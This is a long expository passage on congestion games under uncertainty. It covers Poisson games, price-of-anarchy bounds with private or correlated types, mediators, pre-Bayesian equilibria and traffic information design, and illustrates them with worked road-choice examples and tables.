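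A player who takes part should multiply the prior probability of n players by n, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that three or four drivers, picked at random from a large town, set out on the two roads each morning, and that both numbers are equally likely. A driver who sets out should believe that there are four with probability 4/7, not 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver then takes road A with probability 8/9. Drivers who ignored this adjustment would take road A with probability 9/10.

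If the number of players has a Poisson distribution, a player who makes the adjustment has the same beliefs about the number of *other* players as an outsider has about the total. With mean m, the probability of n players is proportional to m^n/n!. Multiplying by n gives m^n/(n − 1)!, which is proportional to the Poisson probability of n − 1. Myerson calls this match in beliefs environmental equivalence in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games*. His Poisson games, in which the numbers of players of each type are independent Poisson variables, always have an equilibrium, though it may require players to randomise. Myerson also found that only Poisson games have environmental equivalence, and Milchtaich extends this result to games with infinitely many possible types.

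Suppose that the number of drivers on the two roads is Poisson with mean 4. Each driver then expects four others, rather than the three there would be if exactly four people drove. If each takes A with probability p, the expected costs are 1 + 4p on A and 3 + 4(1 − p) on B, which are equal at p = 3/4. On average three drivers take A and one takes B, as in the Wardrop equilibrium with four units of divisible traffic. Each driver's expected cost is 4 instead of 3, however, because a driver adds a whole unit to the load. The numbers on the two roads are independent Poisson variables, and six or more drivers take A on about 8% of mornings.

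The match with Wardrop's loads is an instance of a general result by Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*. If the players become more numerous and their weights shrink towards zero, the random loads in any mixed equilibrium converge to fixed Wardrop loads. If instead every player keeps a weight of 1 but becomes less and less likely to take part, the loads stay random and approach Poisson variables. The averages of these variables are the Wardrop loads of a game with adjusted costs, where the cost at load x is the expected cost to a player who joins a Poisson number of others with mean x. The limit is a Poisson game of Myerson's kind, so his model also describes a large population of drivers who each have a small chance of being on the road in any given ten minutes.

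This second limit may describe ordinary traffic better, because traffic varies from day to day even when nothing unusual happens, while a Wardrop model would predict a single count for any given period. Cominetti and colleagues plot traffic counts on one stretch of road in Dublin for three consecutive ten-minute periods, from 7:00 to 7:30, on every Thursday in 2017 and 2018. They compare the counts with Poisson distributions that have the same averages, and note that earlier measurements were also close to Poisson when congestion was moderate.

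## Do the efficiency bounds survive private information?

The worst-case bounds of 5/2 and 2.618 for affine costs still hold when players have private information, as long as their types are independent. If types are correlated, the total delay in an equilibrium among n players can be about √n times the optimum, even when every road's delay equals its load. Most of that loss comes from the players' lack of information rather than their selfishness, and a mediator who collects their information can sometimes remove it.

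### Two kinds of planner

With private information, Roughgarden defines the price of anarchy as the expected social cost of the worst Bayes-Nash equilibrium divided by the expected social cost of an optimum that a planner chooses after seeing every player's type. In the example of the four drivers who each travel on half of all mornings, the only pure equilibrium is for all four to plan to take road A.

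| Drivers travelling | Probability | Total cost in equilibrium | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 12 |
| Average | | 5 | 4.25 |

The ratio for this equilibrium is 5/4.25, or about 1.18. A planner who had to assign the roads without knowing who would travel would do best by sending three drivers to A and one to B, for an expected cost of 4.5. Relative to that cost, the ratio is 1.11. In *Ordinary and Prophet Planning Under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2025) call this planner an ordinary planner and one who knows who will travel a prophet.

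Roughgarden defines two worst-case ratios, both measured against the prophet. The independent price of anarchy is the highest ratio over all priors in which players' types are independent. The correlated price of anarchy is the highest ratio over all priors, so it is at least as high as the independent one. Complete information is the special case in which every player has only one possible type, so the independent price of anarchy is at least as high as the worst ratio with complete information.

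### Imaginary opponents

A smoothness proof compares each player's equilibrium cost with the cost of switching to their part in the best outcome. With private information, a player cannot work out that part, because the best outcome depends on everybody's types. Roughgarden instead considers a switch in which the player draws imaginary types for the others from the prior, finds the best outcome for those types and their own real type, and plays their part in it. The proof requires only that no player would gain by this switch in equilibrium.

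The proof needs a slightly stronger version of smoothness. Let t and s be any two lists of types, one type for each player. Let b be the best outcome for t, and let a be any outcome that players with the types in s could choose. Then the same λ and μ must always satisfy

sum over all players i of the cost to i, with their type in t, of switching alone from a to b ≤ λ·C(b) + μ·C(a)

The players in a may be making different trips from the players in b. Congestion games with affine costs and equal weights meet this condition with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, because the inequality behind the 5/2 bound depends only on the number of users on each resource, not on where they are going. The proof has four steps.

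1. In equilibrium, each player's expected cost is at most the expected cost of playing their part in the imagined best outcome.
2. The player's real type and the imaginary types together form a list t with the same distribution as a real list. The other players' real types are independent of t, so they can come from a second list s that chance draws separately.
3. Expected values add up, so we can use the same t for all the players instead of letting each imagine their own. The expected social cost of the equilibrium is therefore at most the expected left-hand side of the inequality, where a is what the players do in equilibrium when their types are s.
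4. By the inequality, this is at most λ times the prophet's expected cost plus μ times the expected cost of the equilibrium. The ratio is at most λ/(1 − μ).

Step 2 relies on the types being independent. If they are correlated, a player's own type gives information about what the others are actually doing, and t and s are no longer independent draws.

The 5/2 bound therefore holds when players have equal weights, affine costs and private destinations. If their weights are private, the bound is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618 (Roughgarden's theorem has the right number but a misprint in the formula). This bound also holds when both weights and destinations are private, even if a player's weight depends on their destination, as long as different players' types are independent. Neither bound can be improved for the whole class, because the worst games with complete information already reach these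 values.

Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, independently reached overlapping results and concluded that in such games knowing more does not improve the worst-case guarantee. It can still help in a particular game. If the four drivers knew each morning who was travelling, the average cost of their worst pure equilibrium would be 4.75 instead of 5.

Syrgkanis assumes that types are independent and that a player's cost depends on their own type and on everybody's actions, but not directly on other players' types. Private weights seem to violate the second assumption, since a lorry slows other drivers more than a motorcycle does. Syrgkanis avoids this problem by making weight part of the action. Each player chooses a route and a weight, but may choose only their true weight.

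If every type of a player has the same actions, Syrgkanis needs only the ordinary smoothness of each complete-information game. The proof uses the equilibrium condition a second time to show that no type of a player gains by imitating another type of the same player. This works for payoffs. Syrgkanis states that the results also cover costs, but with costs the extra inequality gives a lower bound on the cost of imitation, and the proof needs an upper bound. The bounds for private weights and destinations don't depend on this argument, since those games meet the stronger condition.

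### A hundred drivers and ten shared roads

Roughgarden also gives a game with correlated types in which the 5/2 bound fails. Suppose there are 100 drivers and 110 parallel roads, and the delay on each road equals its load. Every morning, ten roads are picked at random for everyone to share, and each driver gets a different one of the other 100 as a private road. Each driver sees a list of the 11 roads open to them but cannot tell which one is private. This list is the driver's type.

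The prophet sends every driver to their private road, so everybody has a delay of 1. The drivers have no reason to prefer any road on their list, so there is an equilibrium in which each picks one of the 11 at random. A driver who picks the private road has a delay of 1. On a shared road, each of the 99 others is present with probability 1/11, so the driver expects nine others and a delay of 10. The average delay is (1 + 10 × 10)/11 = 101/11, or about 9.2.

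With n drivers there are √n shared roads, and the ratio grows like √n. For 10,000 drivers it is about 99.

Step 2 of the proof fails because it treats the other drivers' lists as separate draws, when ten of the 11 roads on a driver's list are on everybody else's list too. If the lists were separate draws, the driver would expect to find only 0.9 others on any given road, and a delay of 1.9.

### How much of the loss is selfishness?

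A planner who could not pool the drivers' information could do little better than the drivers themselves. Whatever rule the planner gave them for choosing a road from their lists, each driver would pick their private road only one time in 11, so on average about 91 drivers would use the ten shared roads. Even if the rule spread those drivers evenly, the average delay over all 100 drivers would be about 8.4. The equilibrium is therefore at most 10% worse than the best such a planner could achieve.

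The 5/2 bound holds against an ordinary planner however the types are correlated. The planner's instruction to a player depends only on that player's own type, so the player can consider following it without imagining the other players' types. We can then apply ordinary smoothness to each list of types and take the average, without step 2.

Roughgarden uses this argument for games in which the prophet's optimum is "separable", meaning that each player's part in it depends only on their own type. The road game's optimum would be separable if drivers could recognise their private roads. But the optimum in a routing game is generally not separable, because the best route for one driver depends on where the others are going.

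### Private amounts of traffic

Gairing and colleagues study n users who send private amounts of traffic over m identical links. They define the social cost as the sum of the users' expected delays, so a user with little traffic counts as much as a user with a lot. The price of anarchy is then at most (m + n − 1)/m, even if the users' types are not independent.

As when traffic is known, a user's expected cost in equilibrium is at most their own expected traffic plus 1/m of everybody else's. Summing over users bounds the total expected cost by (m + n − 1)/m times W, the total expected traffic. In any outcome, each user's cost is at least their own traffic, so the total expected cost is at least W. Correlation between users' traffic makes no difference, because the links are identical and only the average traffic enters the calculation. Gairing and colleagues compare the equilibrium with an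 ordinary planner's optimum, but the lower bound W also holds for a planner who knows everyone's actual traffic in advance.

The ratio can be high here even with complete information. Suppose two links serve one user with traffic 1,000 and nine users with traffic 1. If the large user has a link alone, the delays sum to 1,000 + 9 × 9 = 1,081. If everybody picks a link at random, which is also an equilibrium, each small user has an even chance of sharing with the large one, and the sum is about 5,550. This is 5.1 times as much, close to the limit of 5.5. The gap is large because the nine small users' delays make up most of the second sum, although they send less than 1% of the traffic.

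Private information raises the ratio if the social cost is the worst-off user's expected cost. With complete information the ratio is at most 2 − 1/m, or 1.5 for two links, but with private traffic it can come arbitrarily close to (m + n − 1)/m.

For example, suppose ten users share two servers. Each user's job has size 1 on most days but size 1,000,000 on one day in 10,000, independently of the others. If all of them pick servers at random, each has an expected cost of about 555. If they keep one server for the huge jobs and use the other for everything else, small jobs never wait behind huge ones, and each user's expected cost falls to about 110. This gap could not arise with complete information, since each user would have only one size of job.

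### Players who may not turn up

The 5/2 bound holds for any independent types, so it can be far too pessimistic when something is known about the prior. Cominetti and colleagues sharpened it for players who each participate independently with a known probability. They compare the equilibrium with an ordinary planner's solution, where the planner faces the same uncertainty as the players.

Suppose that all players take part with probability p and that the cost of a resource equals its load. A player who takes part expects a cost of 1 + p × (the number of others who plan to use the resource). The game is therefore equivalent to one with complete information and adjusted costs, and the inequality behind the 5/2 bound becomes

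y(1 + pz) ≤ λ·y(1 − p + py) + μ·z(1 − p + pz)

where z players plan to use the resource in equilibrium and y in the best outcome. When p is above about 0.38, the conditions that matter are the same as before, with y = 1 and z equal to 1 or 2. Setting both to equality gives μ = p/(1 + 2p), and λ/(1 − μ) works out as

1 + p + p²/(1 + p)

At p = 1 the bound is 5/2. A different formula applies for p between 1/4 and about 0.38, and for p up to 1/4 the bound is 4/3, the same as for divisible traffic. All these bounds are the best possible for affine costs. If the players' probabilities differ, the bound for the highest probability holds.

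| Probability of taking part | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.58 |

The last column comes mostly from work by Kleer and Schäfer. For the four drivers, p is 1/2 and the ratio against the ordinary planner is 1.11, well below the limit of 1.67.

The efficiency loss can persist even when each player rarely turns up. It vanishes if the number of players is fixed, because they then almost never meet, but with enough players, even rare visits add up to steady traffic. This behaves much like divisible traffic, except that each player who turns up adds one to the load they face. Their expected cost therefore has a constant part even if the actual cost is simply the load. In nonatomic games, costs proportional to the load cause no loss, but adding a constant makes losses like those on Pigou's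 roads possible.

Cominetti and colleagues also cite Correa and others, who prove a similar result for smooth games in which players' participation is correlated in any way, as when bad weather keeps many drivers at home. Unlike the game with 110 roads, these games have no type-dependent choices for correlation to disrupt, because each player decides only what to do if they take part.

### Asking a mediator

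In the game with 110 roads, the drivers' lists together show which roads are shared, so a navigation service that collected all the lists could send every driver to their private road. No driver would gain by lying to the service or ignoring its advice, since no road can have a delay below 1.

In other games a player can gain by lying. Suppose two drivers can take a fast road, which costs 1 alone and 3 each if shared, or a slow road, which always costs 2. In each pure equilibrium one driver takes the fast road and the other the slow one. If the service picks between these equilibria with a coin toss, an honest driver expects a cost of 1.5. A driver who falsely reports that only the fast road goes to their destination always gets it, at a cost of 1, because the service must then send the other driver to the slow road. The equilibrium condition does not prevent this, because it assumes that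 the other players keep their routes when one player deviates.

In *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, Rogers and Roth design a mediator that limits how much one driver's report can change the advice given to the others. The mediator cannot check reports, enforce its suggestions or make drivers take part.

1. Drivers report their types, and the mediator gives each of them a starting route.
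2. It simulates best responses, letting drivers take turns to switch routes, but only if the switch would save them more than a set amount.
3. In place of the exact number of drivers on each road, it uses counts with random noise added.
4. When nobody has a large enough saving left, it tells each driver their own final route.

The noise hides any single driver's effect on the counts, provided that the driver doesn't switch routes too often. Rogers and Roth show that drivers switch rarely enough in large games, where one driver changes the delay on a road only slightly, because someone who has just made a best response has no reason to move again until many others have moved. A driver therefore gains little by lying, since the report hardly affects the routes suggested to others, and reporting the real trip gets the driver good advice for it.

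Honest use of the mediator is then an approximate equilibrium whatever the players' types are. This result requires no prior and holds even when types are correlated. The resulting routes are close to a pure equilibrium of the complete-information game, so with linear costs the 5/2 bound against a prophet holds again, up to an error that shrinks as the game grows.

The error shrinks slowly as the number of drivers, n, grows. If each road's cost lies between 0 and 1 and one more driver changes it by about 1/n, the most a driver can gain by misbehaving is of order L·(m·(log n)^(5/2)/n)^(1/4), where m is the number of roads and L is the largest number on any route. For a million drivers and 100 roads, this is about 0.5 × L, before any constant factor. A trip costs at most L, so the guarantee means little for a network of that size.

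A mediator also creates new equilibria, some of which might be worse than any Bayes-Nash equilibrium. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) considers communication equilibria, in which players report their types to a mediator and receive recommendations, and nobody gains by misreporting, disobeying or both. Fujii proves that, when types are independent, the smoothness bounds on players' payoffs also hold for the communication equilibria that the mediator could produce by giving each player an action for every possible type before learning any types. This result covers games in which a player's type determines which routes are available. Players can approach such equilibria through repeated play if each keeps their regret low, where regret includes what they would have gained by acting as another of their types.

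*The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) shows, for a related class of games, that how much a mediator can help or harm depends on what it knows. Players in these games choose actions that add to a common benefit, with diminishing returns when several choose the same thing. For example, n volunteers may each be able to do a short random list of tasks out of n, and the benefit is the number of tasks that somebody does. A prophet who sees all the lists can get almost every task done. Volunteers who know only their own lists can cover at most about 63% of them, even if they agree on their strategies beforehand. Fujii proves that when types are independent, players can always achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the prophet's benefit. When types are correlated, the share can fall to the order of 1/√n, much as in the game with 110 roads.

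The next table gives the share of the prophet's benefit that the *best* equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve if each player's payoff equals what they add to the total.

| Mediator | Independent types | Correlated types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Of order 1/√n |
| Relies on the players' reports | At most 80% | At most 80% |
| Knows the types | 100% | 100% |

When types are correlated, the worst equilibrium can achieve as little as the order of 1/√n of the prophet's benefit, whichever of these mediators is used. When types are independent, it achieves at least half of that benefit if there is no mediator or if the mediator relies on reports. A mediator who knows the types can lead to a worse equilibrium, with a share as low as 44% in some games with a slightly looser rule for payoffs.

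## What if players cannot attach probabilities to what they do not know?

With a common prior, a driver who doesn't know how many others are on the road still knows how likely each number is. A newcomer to a town may know only that there can't be more than 20. Ashlagi and colleagues studied resource selection games in which players know only such an upper limit. If they all guard against the worst case, they behave as if every possible player had turned up. When costs rise linearly with the load and players all randomise in the same way, this pessimism usually leaves everyone with a lower cost than if they knew the true number.

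### Three ways to choose without a prior

A pre-Bayesian game is a Bayesian game without the common prior. Each player receives a signal that may rule out some of the possible states, but has no probabilities for the rest. The state can determine anything the players don't know, including who is taking part.

The most demanding solution is an ex post equilibrium, in which no player would want to change their choice after learning the state. Such equilibria rarely exist. Suppose that any of the four drivers on the two roads may stay at home. A driver who turns out to be alone has a cost of 1 on road A and 3 on road B, so in an ex post equilibrium all four must plan to take A. But if all four turn up, each has a cost of 4 and could have had 3 on B.

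Players can instead follow a rule for decisions under uncertainty, taking the others' strategies as given. Three such rules lead to three kinds of equilibrium:

- In a **safety-level equilibrium**, each player minimises their highest expected cost over the states they consider possible.
- In a **minimax-regret equilibrium**, each player minimises their highest regret. Regret here is the player's cost in a state minus the lowest cost they could have had in that state, not an average over repeated play. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, a paper first presented in 2004, proposed this solution.
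- In a **competitive-ratio equilibrium**, each player minimises the highest ratio of their cost to the lowest cost they could have had.

The rules can lead to different choices even when only one player has a decision to make. Suppose a driver doesn't know whether there is a football match in town, and the driver's three possible roads take the following times in minutes.

| Road | No match | Match | Highest cost | Highest regret | Highest ratio |
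|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 40 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 8 |
| Main street | 15 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Short cut | 5 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 1.4 |

A driver who has to pick one road takes the ring road under the safety-level rule, the main street under minimax regret and the short cut under the competitive ratio. The safety-level rule depends only on travel times on the day of the match, when every road is at its slowest. The competitive ratio favours the short cut because the main street takes three times as long as the short cut on a quiet day, although the difference is only ten minutes.

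Every finite pre-Bayesian game has an equilibrium of each kind if players can randomise, though the ratio kind also requires positive costs. A player's highest cost, regret or ratio is a convex function of the probabilities with which they choose their actions, so a mix of two best choices is also a best choice. The usual fixed-point proof that Nash equilibria exist therefore still works. The thesis *Robust optimization, game theory, and variational inequalities* proposes a similar model, called a robust game, that attaches no probabilities to what players do not know. It also always has an equilibrium.

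### Playing as if everyone had turned up

In the model of Ashlagi and colleagues, any group of the n potential players may be active. An active player knows the cost functions and n, but not who else is active.

If costs never fall with load, then for any fixed strategies of the other players, an active player's expected cost is highest when all n players are active, whichever resource the player chooses. This highest cost equals the player's expected cost in the ordinary game with n players, so the safety-level equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of that game.

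The ordinary game may have many equilibria, and players who don't know who is present can hardly agree on roles. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore concentrate on the symmetric equilibrium. A finite symmetric game always has one, and the reason there is only one here, when costs strictly increase with load, is as follows:

1. Suppose that each of the other n − 1 players picks a resource with probability p. The resource's expected cost then rises with p. To see why, let each of them draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use the resource if the number is below p. Raising p never removes a user and sometimes adds one.
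2. Suppose there were two different symmetric equilibria, P and Q. The probabilities add up to 1 in both, so some resource r has a higher probability in Q and some resource s has a higher probability in P.
3. By step 1, r costs more in Q than in P, and s costs more in P than in Q.
4. Players sometimes use r in Q, so r costs no more than s there. They sometimes use s in P, so s costs no more than r there.
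5. The cost of r in Q is therefore at most that of s in Q, which is less than that of s in P, which is at most that of r in P. But r costs more in Q than in P, so this is a contradiction.

The game with an unknown number of players therefore has exactly one symmetric safety-level equilibrium. If at most seven drivers can be on the road, each active driver uses the probabilities from the seven-driver game, even if only four are driving.

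### Four drivers who fear there are more

If n drivers each take road A with probability p, they are in equilibrium when the two roads have the same expected cost. That requires 1 + (n − 1)p = 3 + (n − 1)(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2 + 1/(n − 1) for n of 3 or more. If four drivers are actually present, each has an expected cost of 6 − 8p + 6p².

| Upper limit n | Chance of taking A | Cost each driver prepares for | Actual expected cost |
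|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.833 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.375 |
| 7 | 0.667 | 5 | 3.333 |
| 20 | 0.553 | 11.5 | 3.411 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 51.5 | 3.480 |

The first row also gives the cost when all four drivers know that there are four of them. They use A too often because each ignores the delay they cause the others. When they fear a larger crowd, more of them choose B.

The cost is lowest at a limit of seven, and in general at n = 2k − 1 when k players are present. To see why, let b_r be the cost of resource r to a lone user and d_r the amount that each further user adds. If k players all use the same probabilities p_r, each player's expected cost is

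the sum, over every resource r, of p_r × (b_r + (k − 1)·d_r·p_r)

When k players each choose resource r with probability p_r, their expected delay is lowest if b_r + 2(k − 1)·d_r·p_r is the same for every resource in use. Players who prepare for n players equalise b_r + (n − 1)·d_r·p_r. The two conditions match when n − 1 = 2(k − 1), so that each player expects twice as many others as there are. With linear delays, the delay a player causes the others equals the delay they cause that player, so a player who expects twice as many others acts as if they cared about both their own delay and the delay they cause.

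The same formulas show that a limit above the true number of players never raises the expected cost, provided that all the resources are in use. In equilibrium, each p_r is a constant plus another constant times 1/(n − 1), so the expected cost is a parabola in 1/(n − 1). Its lowest point is at 1/(2(k − 1)), halfway between 1/(k − 1), where the players know the true number, and 0, which 1/(n − 1) approaches as the limit grows. The cost is therefore the same at both ends and lower in between. Each of the four drivers saves 2(n − 4)/(n − 1)². A higher limit saves nothing only when every resource costs a lone user the same, because the probabilities then don't depend on n.

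Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Congestion Games with Distance-Based Strict Uncertainty*, found a similar effect of doubling in nonatomic games. Their drivers know the usual load on each road but think the real load could be up to r times as high, and they minimise their worst-case cost. With affine costs, r = 2 leads to the social optimum. In Pigou's example, the drivers treat the narrow road as taking 2x hours, so half of them take the wide road, which is the optimal split. The worst-case price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as r rises from 1 to 2, then rises again. At r = 4, it is back to 4/3 in some two-road networks. Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025), in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, found that mild uncertainty about which roads can become congested also improves traffic, while too much makes it worse.

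The four drivers benefit from overestimating the traffic, since not knowing the number of drivers doesn't help them when they have a correct prior. In the example where three or four drivers are equally likely to set out, drivers who adjust their beliefs as in Milchtaich's random-player games have an expected cost of 23/7, or about 3.29. If they knew the number each morning, their cost would be 3 with three drivers and 3.5 with four, and a driver's average would also be 23/7. With linear costs, the symmetric equilibrium cost rises by the same amount for each additional player, so knowing the number makes no difference on average.

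### When players can divide their traffic

*Two-terminal routing games with unknown active players* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) extended the analysis to networks of any layout in which all players travel between the same two points. Each player has one unit of traffic and can split it among routes. In this model, for a given number of players, each player's cost is the same in every equilibrium, so the comparison does not depend on which equilibrium is chosen.

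With linear costs and k active players, the saving from not knowing k is never negative when the limit n is at most 2k − 1. It is greatest at n = 2k − 1 and shrinks for larger n. On parallel roads with enough players, it reaches zero at n = k(k + 1) − 1 and is negative for higher limits.

Suppose four haulage firms each send one unit over the two roads, where a load of x now costs x on A and x + 2 on B.

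| Upper limit n | Share each firm sends on A | Cost to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.92 |
| 7 | 0.625 | 2.875 |
| 19 | 0.55 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 2.98 |

At a limit of seven, the total cost is 11.5, the lowest possible. A firm already considers the delay its lorries cause one another, so it starts closer to the optimum than the drivers do. A high limit can therefore push the firms so far past the optimum that they would be better off knowing the true number.

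For players who cannot split their traffic, the 2009 paper covers only parallel roads. It left open whether all symmetric equilibria in a general network have the same cost. If they don't, the saving isn't well defined.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The saving is relative to symmetric random play. If the four drivers know their number and settle into a pure equilibrium, each has a cost of 3, lower than any of the drivers' costs in the table. Not knowing the number doesn't help drivers with fixed roles. Suppose there are five potential drivers, one of whom, chosen at random, stays at home. If three of the five plan to take A and two plan to take B, the average cost is still 3. If four plan to take A and one plans to take B, it rises to 3.2. Both plans are safety-level equilibria.

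The theorem also requires enough players for every resource to be in use. If two drivers know they are the only ones, both take A and each has a cost of 2. If they know only that there are at most seven drivers, each takes A with probability 2/3, and each driver's expected cost rises to 2.22.

It also matters that costs are linear. Suppose road A costs 9 + k and road B costs k². Four drivers who know their number have an expected cost of about 10.80 in the symmetric equilibrium. If they know only an upper limit and plan for that many drivers, the expected cost falls to 9.28 with a limit of seven but rises to 11.79 with a limit of 100. Drivers who plan for 100 mostly avoid B because its cost rises steeply, even though it would be low with only four drivers.

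*Leveraging information in vehicular parking games* (Kokolaki, Karaliopoulos and Stavrakakis, 2012) studies a realistic case with non-linear costs. Drivers choose between scarce street parking and a more expensive private car park, and those who find no street space must drive on to the car park. Suppose there are 50 street spaces costing 1 each, the car park costs 5, and trying the street first and failing costs 7 in total. Drivers who know only that there are at most 500 of them try the street with probability 0.3.

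| Drivers present | Average cost if they know the number | Average cost if they know only the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 167 | 5 | 3.9 |

With 167 drivers, about 50 try the street, which is close to ideal. With 60, only about 18 do, and most of the cheap spaces stay empty. Kokolaki and colleagues emphasise cases where less information helps, but their model also implies that less information makes things worse when few drivers are looking for a space.

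Alon, Meir and Tennenholtz (2013), in *The Value of Ignorance about the Number of Players*, allow any cost functions but give the players a prior and consider only pure equilibria. They prove that hiding the number of players can reduce the social cost by a factor of at most n. Revealing the number typically helps, and can reduce the cost by an arbitrarily large factor.

Another objection is that worst-case reasoning ignores evidence. A driver who prepares every morning for a cost of 11.5, but whose average cost is 3.4, has good reason to lower the limit, and the saving disappears as the limit approaches the true number. Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that their players may be too conservative. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists a compromise from work on auctions, in which players consider several probability distributions for the number of participants and guard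 against the worst of them.

The safety-level rule can also fail to distinguish between choices. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, describes two people who each choose where on a street to meet without knowing the other's preferences. If the other person might go to either end, every choice risks missing them, so the rule ranks a spot the other person will never choose as highly as the rest. Nehama proposes breaking ties by the best possible outcome. This would eliminate the symmetric equilibrium in the drivers' game. Both roads have the same worst case there, but A is better for a driver who turns out to be alone, so everyone would choose A.

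The result may also change if players minimise regret, a case that Ashlagi and colleagues left open. A driver then also wants to avoid taking B on a morning when A was empty. With a limit of five, each driver takes A with probability 0.81 in the symmetric minimax-regret equilibrium. Four drivers then have an expected cost of 3.45, slightly less than the 3.5 they would have if they knew that all four were there. With a limit of four, the probability is 0.88 and the expected cost is 3.60, which is more than 3.5.

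## Does more information reduce congestion?

Drivers who overestimate the traffic can end up better off than drivers who know how much there is. Drivers with accurate beliefs can also gain from knowing less. Suppose everybody knows how often a road is blocked, but only a traffic service knows whether it is blocked today. If the service tells everybody, the average trip can get longer. On parallel roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic and only its fixed part varies, telling everybody is the best public announcement, but the service can often shorten the average trip further by giving different drivers different advice.

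### A link that may or may not be free

In Braess's network without the extra link, one unit of divisible traffic splits evenly between two routes and every trip costs 1.5. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) adds a link whose cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

- If drivers don't know the state, they expect the link to cost 0.5. A trip across it would cost 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same as either old route, so nobody gains by using it and every trip costs 1.5.
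- If drivers learn the state each day, they all cross the link when it is free and pay 2. When it costs 1, they ignore it and pay 1.5. The average is 1.75.

No planner could get the average below 1.5 in either state, so ignorance gives the best possible outcome here.

Let b be the cost that drivers expect the link to have, given what they know. If b is below 0.5, a share 1 − 2b of the traffic uses the link and every trip costs 2 − b. If b is above 0.5, nobody uses it and every trip costs 1.5. As b rises, the trip cost falls in a straight line and then stays flat, so it is a convex function of b, and a line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. An announcement replaces one expectation with several possible ones, which average to the original because drivers know how often each announcement is true. The average trip cost is therefore at least as high as it would be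 without the announcement, so no public announcement, however vague, can reduce it in this network.

Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual vehicles and found that the paradox can still occur when drivers learn from their own past trips or use real-time traffic information like that in navigation apps.

### Parallel roads

More information can shorten travel times on two parallel roads like Pigou's. Suppose the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and the wide road takes either half an hour or an hour and a half, with equal chance. Drivers who don't know which expect the wide road to take an hour, so they all take the narrow road and spend an hour on it. If they know before choosing, half of them take each road when the wide road is fast, and everybody travels for 30 minutes. When it is slow,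 they all take the narrow road and travel for an hour. The average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 45.

Drivers' expected travel time is now the smaller of one hour and the time they expect the wide road to take. This is a concave function of their expectations, so spreading those expectations out can lower the average travel time but never raise it, and full disclosure spreads them out as far as possible.

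The same reasoning works for any number of parallel roads, if each road's time is a fixed part plus an amount proportional to its load and only the fixed parts are uncertain. For a given set of roads in use, the equilibrium cost is a straight-line function of the expected fixed times. If an unused road were faster than the others, drivers would move to it and everybody's cost would fall, so the equilibrium uses the set of roads with the lowest cost. The equilibrium cost is therefore the minimum of several straight-line functions, which is concave. In Braess's network, by contrast, drivers who start using the link raise the cost from 1.5 to 2 − b, so the equilibrium cost is the higher of the two.

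Griesbach and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form and one origin and destination, full disclosure is always the best public signal if and only if the network is series-parallel. Series-parallel networks are also the ones in which the ordinary Braess paradox cannot occur. Every other network contains a copy of Braess's network, and they chose costs that reproduce the example with the uncertain link.

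The theorem is sensitive to its assumptions, as three of their examples with two parallel roads show:

- With curved costs, silence can be better. Let one road cost x² and the other x² + 1, and let chance decide each day which is which. Informed drivers all take the road without the surcharge and pay 1. Uninformed drivers split evenly and pay 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 on average.
- With uncertain slopes, a half-truth can be better. In state 1, the first road costs 1 and the second costs its load. In state 2, the first road costs its load and the second costs 2. Full disclosure gives a cost of 1 in both states. If the planner also announces state 1 on a quarter of the days when state 2 holds, the average falls to 0.925.
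- With two groups of drivers, silence can again be better. In the example, half the traffic can use only one of the roads. Disclosure draws the other half onto that road on some days, and the average cost is 1 instead of 0.875.

Drivers may also be uncertain about how many people are travelling. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two roads. The travel time on the first equals its load, and on the second it is always 5/6. The traffic is 1/2 or 1 with equal chance. Drivers who know only these probabilities all take the first road, for an expected total travel time of 0.625. If they know the volume, some switch on busy days and the total falls to about 0.542. Here too, full disclosure is always optimal if and only if the network is series-parallel. When the same researchers tested models of real road networks,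 which are not series-parallel, full disclosure was still optimal in most cases. Full disclosure does harm on some networks, but they may be uncommon.

### Giving drivers different advice

In some games, public announcements cannot help, even though private advice removes the whole loss from selfishness. In Pigou's original example, the wide road always takes an hour. Suppose that on half of all days an accident adds two hours to the narrow road. The average trip still takes an hour whatever the service announces, because drivers either fill the narrow road until it is as slow as the wide one or avoid it.

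Now the service sends each driver a private recommendation. After an accident, it recommends the wide road to everybody. On clear days, it recommends the narrow road to a random half of the drivers and the wide road to the rest.

1. A driver with advice to take the narrow road knows that it is clear and will take 30 minutes, so they follow the advice.
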